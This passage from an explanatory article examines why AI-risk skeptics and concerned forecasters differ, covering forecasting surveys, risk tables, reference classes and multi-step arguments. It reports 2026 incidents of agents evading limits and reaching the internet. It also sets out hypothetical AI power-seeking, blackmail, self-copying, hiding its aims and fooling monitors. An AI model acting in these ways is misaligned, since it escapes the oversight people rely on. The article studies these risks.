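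The incidents should still have raised most people's probability of a "yes", particularly among skeptics, whose median had been 1%. That need not have moved their estimate of catastrophe far, because even a definite "yes" would have brought the median skeptic's estimate only to 1%. People also disagree about what the incidents mean. Techdirt objects that the word "rogue" misleadingly treats software like a person. In Anthropic's four cases, the models had been told that they were in a simulation, and a configuration error had connected them to the internet. A skeptic can see this as mainly a human mistake, but Anthropic judged that the models were misaligned because they discounted signs that the systems were real.

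The question about **power-seeking and shutdown** is harder to resolve. Among the 2023 questions, it was the fourth most informative for the skeptics. A "yes" requires developers to try to disable or destroy an AI system of their own that cost at least $10 million to develop, after it shows power-seeking behavior. Qualifying behaviors include hacking on its own initiative and evading its developers' attempts to limit it. On an ordinary reading, the 2026 incidents meet the power-seeking part of this requirement.

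The condition that a developer then tried to disable the system hasn't been met, on the more natural reading of its wording. Rein links to an OpenAI report on an agent that used the internet's address-lookup system to reach an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the agent within 15 minutes, and OpenAI ended the run two and a half hours later. Ending a run stops one copy of the model but leaves the model available for other runs. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) records that OpenAI also stopped training its leading models on the live internet in October, but this restricts training and doesn't disable any system. The wording doesn't define "system", so someone could argue that a single run counts as one.

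These responses also matter to the dispute because skeptics had expected society to react to early signs of danger. A US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on the incidents in September, where METR's president testified (Painter 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). The incidents could therefore make a skeptic more worried about what AI will do and less worried about whether people will stop it.

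### Current estimates of the risk

The most recent large set of human estimates comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the institute surveyed between 19 May and 10 June 2026. LEAP defines a catastrophe as a five-year period in which more than a tenth of the people alive at the start die. In September 2026 the institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard on which four leading AI models forecast similar events. The table gives the median probabilities that AI will cause such a catastrophe.

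| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, if AI progress to 2030 is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, if AI progress to 2030 is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AIRO's AI models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The 2022 tournament used almost the same definition, and its AI experts gave a median of 12% by 2100, compared with 5% for LEAP. The two panels were made up of different people, which could easily account for the lower figure even if experts did not become less worried as AI outran their forecasts. The tournament had about 30 AI experts, and many of its experts had links to effective altruism. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) drew on 277 experts, including 60 economists, 63 computer scientists and 97 researchers at think tanks.

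Definitions can make an even larger difference. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk to have at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. Losses of $100 billion could count as catastrophic in that study, which helps explain why its estimates are so much higher than LEAP's 0.3% by 2030. LEAP's members also gave much higher figures for smaller harms. The median expert put the chance of AI causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in one event by 2050 at 62%, and the median superforecaster put it at 70%.

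There is reason for some caution about AIRO's figures. Each model does its own web research and can probably find the estimates people have published, so its forecast isn't an independent check on them. The models' estimates for 2050 also ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. Alexander reports that AI forecasters now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that they did significantly worse on conditional forecasts when the institute tested them about a year earlier.

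For one of AIRO's conditional forecasts, the institute had each model forecast risk on the assumption that the best AI six months later would score at the 75th percentile of the model's own forecast for a general index of capability. The risk forecast for 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would take 0.47% to about 0.67%. The effect is larger in LEAP's comparison, where the experts' median estimate of risk by 2050 and by 2100 is five times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one. This is because LEAP's scenarios are much further apart. In the slow one, AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at both cognitive and physical tasks.

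Even if rapid progress made the risk five times higher, most people's estimates would change only modestly. Suppose someone puts the risk by 2050 at 5% if AI progress is rapid and 1% if it isn't, and the surprises of 2025 and 2026 lead them to raise the probability of rapid progress from 20% to 50%. Their overall estimate rises from 1.8% to 3%. That is a reasonable response to the evidence, but it is tiny compared with a 250-fold disagreement. People could therefore take AI progress seriously and still have changed their estimates only slightly since 2022.

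It is unknown whether even that shift occurred, because researchers do not appear to have asked the tournament's or the collaboration's participants for new estimates since these surprises. The closest evidence comes from McCaslin and colleagues, who found that two of seven superforecasters had raised their estimates about fourfold between two surveys, but that was before 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes AIRO as running weekly, but its forecasts won't settle the question either, because it uses the highest-scoring models available. As newer models replace the present ones, a change in the forecasts could again come from a change of membership.

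A repeat survey of the superforecasters would be especially useful. Their median estimate of existential risk from AI by 2100 was 0.38% in the tournament, and one of the 2023 questions was whether it would be at least 5% in a new survey in 2030. For the skeptics, this was the most informative near-term question.

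## Different expectations for the rest of the century and beyond

Events before 2030 explain little of the gap, so the two sides may expect different things later on. At a participant's suggestion, Rosenberg and colleagues surveyed both groups about the effects of AI over the next thousand years. The skeptics, like the concerned group, expected AI to keep advancing. Their median probability that AI would surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 was 90%, compared with 88% for the concerned group. Rosenberg and colleagues call this "powerful AI" and would count it as achieved once more than 60% of a panel of US economists agreed that it existed.

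The two groups also gave similar total probabilities of severe harm from AI within a thousand years, 30% for the skeptics and 40% for the concerned group. Severe harm meant human extinction, the loss of more than half the population, or very low well-being, defined as an average life satisfaction below 4 out of 10 in the median country. In 2020 to 2022, the median country was Bolivia, with a score of about 5.7.

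| Severe harm from AI | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the columns don't add up to exactly 100%. The totals of 30% and 40% come from the last row.

The concerned group expected one dangerous period, and thought that people who got through it would probably be safe. The skeptics expected a smaller danger that lasts for centuries. By these medians, if the world reached 2100 without severe harm, a skeptic would put the chance of such harm over the following century at about 13%, while a concerned person would put it at less than 5%.

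### How far the thousand-year totals agree

The similar totals hide a large difference in what each side feared. The survey broke down the outcomes by 2100.

| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| People use AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| AI intentionally causes extinction | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction by accident or as a side effect | 3% | 0.01% |
| AI more than halves the population without extinction | 5% | 1% |
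| Very low well-being, mainly because people misuse AI | 2% | 4% |
| Very low well-being, mainly because of AI itself | 1% | 2.5% |
| Powerful AI in wide use, middling well-being (4 to 8) | 10% | 25.5% |
| Powerful AI in wide use, high well-being (above 8) | 38% | 13.5% |
| Powerful AI exists but isn't widely used | 4% | 20.4% |
| No powerful AI | 12% | 10% |

Extinction makes up about two-thirds of the harm the concerned group expected, but less than 1% of the harm the skeptics expected. The skeptics mostly feared misery this century, for example under a worldwide surveillance state. The concerned group also gave the best outcome nearly three times the probability that the skeptics did, so it expected AI to turn out either very well or very badly, while the skeptics put more weight on futures in between.

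The agreement over a thousand years therefore depends a lot on a definition that counts extinction and widespread misery as the same event. Nobody asked the groups to divide the harm after 2100 by type, so extinction could account for most of the skeptics' 12% and 20% or for very little. The totals are also further apart than they look, because more than three-quarters of the concerned group gave a higher total than the median skeptic.

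Some of the agreement is real, because the skeptics did think AI had a substantial chance of eventually doing severe harm. One of them, James, said their view of existential risk would be substantially different for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. But a small yearly risk adds up to a large one over a thousand years, so two people can agree on the total risk over that period while disagreeing about the risk during the lifetimes of people now alive.

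### From capable AI to overwhelmingly capable AI

The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force that determines what happens in the future was 2045. The skeptics' median date was 2450, and three of them answered "never". To count as displacing humans, AI would have to hold at least as much power over them as humans held over other species in 2023.

Some of the 405-year difference may come from the question's wording. A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether it would count as AI displacing humans if people deferred to AI advisers who served their interests, or gradually turned themselves into AIs. Some skeptics expected people and AI to merge in ways the question didn't cover. But the skeptics' date is also about 350 years after most of them expected powerful AI, and they gave reasons for the delay.

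Skeptics thought an AI could do 95% of cognitive work and still need people for the rest, much as self-driving cars handled ordinary roads long before they could cope with unusual situations. They also expected physical skill to lag behind reasoning, and thought an AI would need physical skill to control resources. Several doubted that language models could lead to general intelligence without new ideas. Two said in follow-up interviews that they would change their views on AI progress if AI could learn from sensory data as humans do. Skeptics also argued that even a finished technology spreads slowly, because firms have to reorganise around it and people stay attached to what they already use.

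Concerned participants replied that AI could supply the missing ideas itself. Once AI matched human researchers, companies could run many copies cheaply, which would speed up work on the next generation. Quentin, one of them, argued that an AI wouldn't need robots, since it could do much through computers and could bribe or blackmail people into acting for it. Ume thought more computing power alone would not produce superintelligence, but that a clever combination of existing methods might.

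Progress since 2023 has weakened the argument that language models were close to their limits. It has weakened the argument about slow adoption less, since AI has not yet had a large effect on output or employment. Robotics is also a weaker crux than the skeptics' arguments suggest. One question was whether an AI system could assemble a complicated model car from instructions by 2030. Flint, a skeptic who thought AI would need a large physical presence before it could threaten humanity, gave this a 75% chance, but would have kept a 1.1% estimate of catastrophe either way. A system that could assemble the car would still be far from able to run an economy without people.

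### Whether AI would have a reason to kill everyone

Both groups thought an AI could acquire dangerous goals, but the skeptics saw no good reason to think such goals were more likely than harmless ones. Gus put the chance that a sentient AI would seek human extinction at 15%, and thought some other skeptics would find this too high. An AI might be indifferent to people and spend its time on mathematics. Blake compared humans to cockroaches, which people kill in their kitchens but have never tried to exterminate worldwide. Others pointed out that violence and deception have drawbacks even for a capable agent, and that systems trained on human data would probably absorb human values.

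The concerned group answered that an AI could cause extinction even if that wasn't its goal. Almost any large project uses energy and materials, and people would be in the way or might build a rival AI. Stella argued that limiting an AI's goals wouldn't reliably help, because a system with a modest goal can still gain from acquiring resources, and somebody would eventually build one with an unlimited goal. Stella also doubted that training on human data was reassuring, because a network could copy human behavior in training without copying the thinking behind it, then act quite differently in a new situation.

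The two sides then debated whether an AI would need Earth. Flint suggested that it would leave quickly, since nearly all the universe's resources are elsewhere. Xander, on the concerned side, replied that an AI would have the fewest resources when it began expanding into space, so Earth's would be most useful then. Blake questioned why an immortal machine would want to expand endlessly. Neither side could test these claims on the kind of AI they were discussing.

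The survey results suggest that different expectations about AI's goals account for a large part of the gap. The groups' medians differed about 800-fold before rounding on intentional extinction by AI, but only 18-fold on extinction that people cause deliberately with AI. In the second case a human supplies the motive, so the AI's own goals matter much less, but it must still be powerful enough, find a way to kill everyone and overcome any defence. The comparison is imperfect, because both groups may have agreed that very few people want to end humanity, and because someone who expects people to lose control of AI will assign a lower probability to misuse.

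### How hard it is to kill everyone

Skeptics argued that extinction is much harder to cause than mass death. Gus thought that an all-out nuclear war would be highly likely to kill 60% of humanity but unlikely to kill 99.99%. Claire mentioned Iqaluit, a Canadian town of nearly 10,000 people reachable only by air or sea. Ike noted that about three-quarters of Papua New Guinea's people live by subsistence in rural areas, so a disaster that spared them would leave more than seven million survivors there alone. A weapon that could in theory kill everyone would still have to reach all these places before people could isolate themselves or fight back.

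The concerned group objected that this treats the world as fixed. Pascal imagined an AI that first spends years growing the economy and winning public support, and in the process draws people out of remote places and learns where the rest live. Only then could it kill everyone. Vincent thought an AI would need to do much less. An AI exceptionally good at breaking into computers could copy itself widely, then order dangerous pathogens from automated laboratories or persuade people to make them. Ume added that people's failure to think of a method is not very reassuring, since a superintelligence could think of methods they had missed.

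The skeptics' median forecast for AI killing more than 60% of humanity was 1%, and the concerned group's was 32%. This question separates this dispute from the others, because survivors in Iqaluit wouldn't affect the answer. The groups' final forecasts of existential catastrophe were 0.12% and 20%, or about an eighth and five-eighths of their mass-death forecasts. These ratios suggest that the groups differed about fivefold on how likely mass death was to become an existential catastrophe, but 32-fold on how likely AI was to cause mass death. The ratios are only approximate, since they combine medians and an existential catastrophe could also happen slowly.

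The 32-fold difference may understate the disagreement about AI turning on people. Blake put the chance of losing 60% of humanity at 1.5%, partly because AI might help someone make a lethal virus, or upset the balance of power and lead to a nuclear war. Riley, in the concerned group, was instead thinking of an AI misaligned enough to kill 60% of people on its own, and expected it to have no particular reason to spare the rest.

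### How well society would respond

James compared society to an immune system and expected early harm from AI to provoke a defence before anything worse happened. James thought other AI systems would help by searching for misaligned ones. After ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, Kim became more confident that governments would regulate AI, and expected attention to grow as AI became more powerful.

James also described a "warning paradox", in which the more people worry about AI, the more they do to prevent a disaster. James's low forecast therefore depended partly on the high forecasts of safety researchers. This is consistent as long as those researchers do worry and their work succeeds. If they all adopted James's forecast and relaxed, James would no longer have this reason for it.

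Riley replied for the concerned group that nuclear weapons had spread despite efforts to stop them, that governments had handled climate change badly, and that regulation usually comes years after the first problems. Competition makes this worse. A company may accept a small chance of causing a catastrophe in return for a larger chance of great wealth, because it would keep the wealth while everyone shared the danger.

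It is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from disagreement about society's response. Some skeptics named it as their main disagreement with the concerned group, but nobody in the concerned group did. The skeptics also thought mandatory testing of AI by 2030 was much less likely than the concerned group did, so they were relying less on particular laws than on society's general ability to react once danger became obvious. That would work if AI did limited damage first, but not if a capable system concealed its aims until nobody could stop it. So a person's confidence in society's response depends partly on how quickly they expect AI to become overwhelmingly powerful.

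### What very fast growth would mean

The collaboration had one forecasting question that extended well beyond 2030. Participants estimated the probability that, by 2070, world output in some year would be more than 15% above the highest output of any earlier year, so that a rebound from a recession wouldn't count. The skeptics' median was 2% and the concerned group's was 43%. Every concerned participant gave a probability of at least 15%, and no skeptic gave one above 11.2%.

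For the concerned group, this question was more informative than any question about events by 2030. The answer would capture a median of 8.9% of the maximum value of information, compared with 0.02% for the skeptics. Of the 22 participants, ten thought such growth would mean a higher risk of existential catastrophe, eight a lower risk, and four no change.

| If growth exceeds 15% | Concerned | Skeptics | Total |
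|---|---|---|---|
| Higher risk | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Lower risk | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| No change | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Vincent and Stella, both in the concerned group, disagreed about whether AI-driven economic growth would be a sign of higher or lower risk. Vincent thought that an AI able to transform the economy would have a lot in common with one able to destroy the world, and would put the risk at 60% if the growth happened and 13.9% if it didn't. Stella would put it at 1% if the growth happened and 19.8% if it didn't. Stella had noticed that the question excluded anything produced by AI outside human control, so anyone who missed this detail was forecasting a different event. Growth that counted would show that people had learned to control very powerful systems, which could then help control later ones.

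The skeptics' low expectations for growth can't simply explain their low estimates of risk. If Vincent accepted their 2% chance of such growth and kept the same conditional forecasts, Vincent's estimate of the risk of catastrophe would fall from 30% to about 15%. Stella's would rise from 10% to about 19%. Their estimates would be much closer to each other but still far above the skeptics'. The growth question was also one of the strongest divergent cruxes. If such growth probably won't happen, people who reason like Stella should on average become more worried, while most skeptics would barely change their minds.

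Many economists now take the possibility of such a transformation seriously. In July, more than 200 economists, AI researchers, executives and Nobel laureates warned of a change that could be larger than the Industrial Revolution and much faster, according to *We Must Act Now* (2026), a summary of their statement by the law firm CMS. They urged governments to prepare for the economic consequences, and people on either side of Vincent and Stella's disagreement could support that preparation.

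### "AI as Normal Technology" and "AI 2027"

A similar dispute has been going on in public since April 2025, when Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and progress then accelerates dramatically. Two weeks later, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expected AI to have profound effects, but objected to treating it like a separate species.

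In July 2025, members of both camps spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future, and were surprised to find none. Asterisk published their joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, that November. Both sides expected AI to remain a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning systems that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best humans. They thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and that the world would not be normal if it arrived within a decade. They also agreed that alignment is unsolved and that AI should not control critical systems.

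Not all of the near-term forecasts they agreed on have held up. They expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently, but by October 2026 it had solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics.

The main difference was over what comes afterwards. In November 2025, three of the *AI 2027* team gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. They argued that no laboratory could produce strong AGI by improving models alone, because such a system would have to learn from use in the real world, which takes time. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), the philosopher Dan Williams separates each main claim of those who expect superintelligence soon into a view about where AI is heading and a view about speed and scale. The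 groups in 2023 likewise agreed that AI would surpass people at most cognitive work but disagreed about how much would follow and how soon.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI systems will continue to be misaligned, often in ways that tests miss, which is more than many of the 2023 skeptics conceded. But they had already argued, in a guide to their position in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that people can control AI without aligning it, and that this doesn't seem particularly hard. *AI 2027* agrees about weaker systems but expects such controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. This part of the dispute is therefore more about whether anything outside the AI can contain it than about whether AI will have bad goals.

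Narayanan and Kapoor also write in the guide that a new AI breakthrough shouldn't make anyone doubt their view, because they predict slow effects, not slow technical progress. The 2023 skeptics similarly gave most technical milestones no weight. But Narayanan and Kapoor make a partial exception for recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds better AI. They don't think it would lead to superintelligence, since the obstacles lie outside the system, but they admit that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if it happens. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, repeats that the framework holds unless there is such a discontinuity.

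Their opponents think self-improvement could happen soon. In November, Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #195* (2026) that superintelligent AI researchers might or might not arrive within a year if trends continued. *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (Axios, 2026) reports that AI companies and investors are increasingly organising around the possibility that the self-improvement loop is beginning to close. This makes self-improvement a better candidate for a shared crux than most of the questions in the 2023 collaboration, provided the two sides can agree on what would count as self-improvement.

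That won't be easy, because automating research can mean several things. In a note on Anthropic's own measurements, Narayanan distinguishes between handing tasks to AI, automating the whole research process, and making faster progress. Even if AI did every task that people could specify, people would still have to decide what needs doing and connect the results, which would give them chances to keep control. On the view in *AI 2027*, the same degree of automation could be a sign that an intelligence explosion was close. Narayanan agrees that a fully closed loop, with no people in it, could remove those chances, and he considers it a better target for regulation than computing power.

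## Worldview: starting assumptions, comparisons and the weight of theory

When the two sides argued about what an AI would want, or whether anyone could survive if it attacked, they often ended up disagreeing about how to reason about such questions. Rosenberg and colleagues' fourth hypothesis was that the groups held different worldviews that extend beyond AI, and the researchers concluded that this partly explained the disagreement.

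Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claims were extraordinary. The skeptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly and that humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, so they wanted unusual evidence that AI would end this pattern within decades. The concerned group started from the fact that many large mammals died out when humans arrived, so they thought it extraordinary to expect people to survive safely beside something more intelligent. Teshi, a concerned participant, called the two ways of reasoning "default-success" and "default-failure".

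A starting assumption matters most when evidence is weak. Suppose one person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and another puts it at 25%, and both see something that they agree is ten times as likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it isn't. The odds rise tenfold for each of them, which takes the first person to about 1% and the second to about 77%. They have responded to the evidence in the same way and still disagree widely. To reach 25%, the first person would need evidence more than 300 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't.

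### How good the evidence for this finding is

The evidence on worldviews is weaker than the evidence on cruxes. Rosenberg and colleagues drew on what participants wrote and said during the project and in a survey afterwards. They mostly report that a belief seemed more common in one group, without counting who held it. They did count three skeptics who named the long chain of events needed for extinction as their main disagreement with the other side. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, told Rodriguez and Harris that worldviews are much harder to study with data. He called the evidence for a difference strong, but said the team could not confidently give a coherent account of the two worldviews.

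People's stated reasons can also come after their conclusions. Someone who already thinks the risk is tiny may readily say they distrust long arguments. The difference may also come from training, since most of the skeptics were superforecasters, who are used to starting from base rates (how often similar things have happened before).

Two findings suggest that starting points affected the numbers. One concerned participant lowered their forecast after learning more about how often species died out once humans arrived, so that forecast rested at least partly on the comparison. In the 2022 tournament, people's estimates of different risks were correlated, which Karger thinks may reflect a general belief about how fragile the world is. The correlation could also arise if some people use larger numbers than others for unlikely events. There is therefore fairly good evidence that the groups reasoned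 differently, but almost none about how much of the 250-fold gap this explains.

### Choosing a reference class

Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to turn a comparison, such as Blake's between AI risk and the fears about Y2K, into a starting probability. If something has happened s times in n cases, the rule gives a probability of (s + 1) / (n + 2) that it will happen in the next one. The counts in this table are only illustrative, but they show how much the starting probability depends on the choice of comparison.

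| Reference class | Cases | Extinctions | Starting probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centuries of human existence | 2,000 | 0 | 0.05% |
| Predictions that something new would end humanity | 200 | 0 | 0.5% |
| Major new technologies | 20 | 0 | 4.5% |
| Large mammal species that met humans | 100 | 50 | 50% |

The highest starting probability is a thousand times the lowest, a wider range than the gap between the two groups' medians. The figure for new technologies is also higher than any skeptic's forecast. None of the 20 technologies killed everyone, and the figure is high only because 20 cases are too few to support a lower one. Under this rule, starting at 0.1% requires about a thousand cases without an extinction, and there haven't been a thousand technologies comparable to electricity. Skeptics who start from technology must therefore have other reasons for their low forecasts, such as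 the difficulty of killing everyone.

Survival also biases two of the classes, predictions of human extinction and the centuries humanity has lived through. Nobody would be alive to record an extinction, so any surviving civilization will find that every such prediction failed and that it survived every century, however dangerous its past was. Failed predictions of smaller disasters are better evidence, because people would have survived to record one that came true.

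The comparison with other mammals is also inconclusive. Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees have lost power over their future to humans, although no single person or institution rules the world. But chimpanzees still exist, so the comparison is better evidence for a high probability that people would lose control to a more intelligent AI than for a high probability of extinction. Skeptics can also reasonably stress that people design and test AI systems and have some chance to switch them off, which mammoths could not do with humans.

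No rule clearly picks out one reference class. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. The narrowest class for AI is the arrival of machines more capable than people, which has no past cases, so a forecaster has to widen it to include other technologies or other intelligent beings. Reichenbach's rule doesn't determine which of these is the smaller step.

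Forecasters could instead average several classes, but the result depends on the weights and the averaging method. Suppose someone gives a 10% weight to a class that implies a 50% risk and a 90% weight to one that implies 0.1%. Averaging the probabilities gives 5.1%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds, the method behind the compromise probabilities in the 2023 collaboration, gives 0.2%. Averaging the probabilities is correct if each weight is the person's probability that the class gives the true level of risk.

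On that reading, even a 1% weight on the mammals adds half a percentage point, five times the median skeptic's forecast of 0.1%. This supports the argument of Wesley, a concerned participant, that people should doubt any extremely confident starting point when several reference classes are plausible. The argument is stronger against a forecast of 0.1% than for one of 25%, because it also counts against relying on the mammals alone. Wesley accepted, too, that many reference classes count strongly against very fast economic growth.

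### Arguments with many steps

Skeptics often treated extinction as the end of a long chain of events. If extinction takes six steps, each with a 50% chance given the earlier ones, its probability is 0.5^6, or about 1.6%. Flint, a skeptic, thought extinction would also require one of the worst possible outcomes at each step.

Concerned participants reversed the argument. Teshi thought that several things had to go right for people to survive. If survival depends on six independent safeguards, each with a 90% chance of working, the chance that all of them work is only 53%.

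Both calculations are correct, but they make different assumptions about the world, mainly about whether a single failure is enough to cause a catastrophe. If the safeguards back each other up, all six have to fail. Both calculations also treat the failures as independent, but one cause might defeat every safeguard at once.

| Six safeguards, each 90% likely to work | Independent failures | All fail together or not at all |
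|---|---|---|
| One failure causes a catastrophe | 47% | 10% |
| Only six failures cause a catastrophe | 0.0001% | 10% |

If the safeguards fail independently, the risk is almost half in one case and one in a million in the other, even though each safeguard is equally reliable in both. If the safeguards either all work or all fail, their arrangement doesn't affect the risk.

Much of the apparent dispute about trusting long arguments is therefore about how safeguards would work. Gus, a skeptic, made nearly this point by noting that concluding one mistake could be fatal itself requires several assumptions. James expected early harm to provoke a defence, which suggests that one failure would not be fatal. The possibility of deception is a reason to expect safeguards to fail together, because an AI that could fool one monitor could probably fool others. Engineers can study some of this in present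 systems by testing whether an AI that gets past one safeguard also tends to get past the rest.

An argument also has no fixed number of steps. Wesley summed up the case for concern by saying that people are trying to build something powerful enough to kill everyone if it wanted to, seem to be making progress, and don't know how to control what it would want. Wesley didn't find this convoluted, but a skeptic could divide the same claim into a dozen conditions.

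### Carlsmith's estimate, premise by premise

Carlsmith's report is the best-known attempt to put numbers on such an argument. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked superforecasters to review the report and estimate the probability of each of its premises. Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's employer, paid for the work, and Carlsmith published the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Each probability in the table is conditional on the earlier premises being true, and all cover the period up to 2070.

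| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI that plans and acts toward goals | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
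| This leaves nearly all of humanity permanently without power | 40% | 5% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six multiplied together | 5.1% | 0.2% |

The product of the superforecasters' probabilities for the first three premises is twice Carlsmith's, but their product for the last three is about 49 times lower than his. The superforecasters and Carlsmith differ most over whether AI that had already done enormous damage would go on to take power from everyone. Carlsmith considers the last premise largely a matter of philosophy and ethics, so he was less inclined to defer to forecasters about it.

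One objection to such lists is that they make the final probability too low. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. Carlsmith describes two ways it can happen. When people judge a later premise, they may not fully imagine that the earlier ones have come true. For example, if alignment has proved hard and companies badly want to use these systems anyway, serious failures become much more likely than they seem today. People may also hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise lowers the result. Someone who splits a near certainty into 20 premises and gives each one 90% ends up at 12%.

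An estimate based on a list can also be too low because the list leaves out other routes to the same outcome. For instance, people might build dangerous systems out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith would add perhaps one or two percentage points for such cases.

Carlsmith replies that a short argument, or a direct guess at the conclusion, may hide how many things have to be true. As a check, Carlsmith reworked the argument into three premises with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gave about 5%. But Carlsmith was by then used to thinking in terms of the original six premises, so the agreement isn't strong evidence that the number of premises didn't matter.

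The superforecasters' answers may show some of the suspected bias. Their median probability that all six premises were true was 1%, five times the product of their medians for the separate premises. However, the product of a group's medians for separate premises need not equal its median for all of them together, so it is unclear how much of the difference is bias. Even a fivefold bias would account for only a small part of a 250-fold disagreement.

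The total is also unstable. Using low and high values for each premise, Carlsmith got results from about 1% to about 40%. Carlsmith's central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on mood and which considerations came to mind, and in May 2022 Carlsmith raised it to more than 10%. The list is therefore more useful for finding where two people disagree than for establishing that the risk is 5%.

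Carlsmith also shared some of the skeptics' doubts. The whole picture felt like "a very specific way things could go", and Carlsmith had a general sense that such visions of the future usually turn out wrong. Carlsmith tried to allow for this roughly in the probabilities. One person can thus reason in both styles and still have to decide how much weight to give each.

### Theory and demonstration

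Blake, the skeptic, thought that when theory meets reality, "reality usually overwhelms theory", except perhaps when the theory has a firm basis in mathematics. Discussions of thought experiments at college had convinced Gus that people should treat them with great skepticism. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the skeptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments for AI risk but would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous abilities.

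The question about a widely accepted theoretical solution to alignment came close to testing this. The skeptics and the concerned group both gave such a solution a median 5% chance by 2030. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance of catastrophe was 2% with such a solution and 23.8% without one, while the skeptics' median was 0.1% in either case.

Both groups gave the solution the same chance, so their expectations about whether researchers will find one explain none of the gap between the medians. The groups disagree about what a solution would change. The concerned group puts a great deal of trust in theory, since it expects that a theoretical result would remove more than nine-tenths of the danger, even though companies would still have to turn it into working systems and choose to use them.

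It is less clear that the skeptics' answer shows distrust of theory. They may have thought that alignment was never the main thing keeping people safe. Someone who feels safe because killing everyone is difficult, or because AI will arrive slowly, has little reason to feel safer once alignment is solved. Skeptics also might not have trusted the verdict that it was solved, since experts chosen by the concerned group would have made that decision. Their low starting forecast doesn't fully explain their answer, because a collapse in AI investment would have halved their median forecast.

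Not every demonstration would have moved the skeptics. Their median would be 0.15% if researchers published at least four demonstrations of instrumental convergence in AI models, compared with 1% after a positive finding on the METR question, which would be evidence that a system could do something dangerous. The skeptics seem to have wanted evidence of danger in particular, and a correct theory doesn't necessarily provide it.

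### Whether one number can express ignorance

Some critics think the groups' probabilities hide what the groups actually disagree about. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that a single probability mixes randomness with ignorance. Lohn gives the example of a six-sided die. A player has seen three sides, one with a star and two blank, and might therefore put the chance of rolling a star at one in three. But depending on the unseen sides, the chance could be as low as one in six or as high as four in six.

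Lohn borrows two terms for these other figures. **Belief** is the strength of the evidence for an outcome, here 1/6. **Plausibility** is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it, here 4/6. The difference between them is ignorance. An expert on AI risk would divide 100% among evidence for catastrophe, evidence against it and ignorance. The corresponding probability is the evidence for catastrophe divided by the total evidence for and against it.

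By this method, two people could have exactly the same Belief in catastrophe and still reproduce the medians of the 2023 collaboration:

| | Evidence for (Belief) | Evidence against | Ignorance | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptic | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 50.05% | 0.1% |
| Concerned person | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 99.85% | 25% |

These two would agree about the case for catastrophe and disagree only about the case against it and how much they don't know. Lohn presents this as a mathematical possibility. Judging by the groups' arguments, Lohn expects that they differed in Belief too, but nobody asked them for the extra figures.

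Someone whose 25% estimate rested on so little evidence should expect any solid new information to change it a lot. The conditional forecasts suggest that the concerned group wasn't in this position, because their median would be between 17% and 32% after 29 of the 36 near-term events in the study. Either they thought they already had substantial evidence, or they thought these events would provide very little.

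The method has its own difficulties. In Lohn's example, two experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If they assign the rest to ignorance, their combined Belief in catastrophe is 32%. If they assign the rest to there being no catastrophe, their combined Belief is 3% or 4%, depending on the rule for combining them. Lohn admits that the different techniques can produce strange results, and that experts would still be trying to quantify the unknowable.

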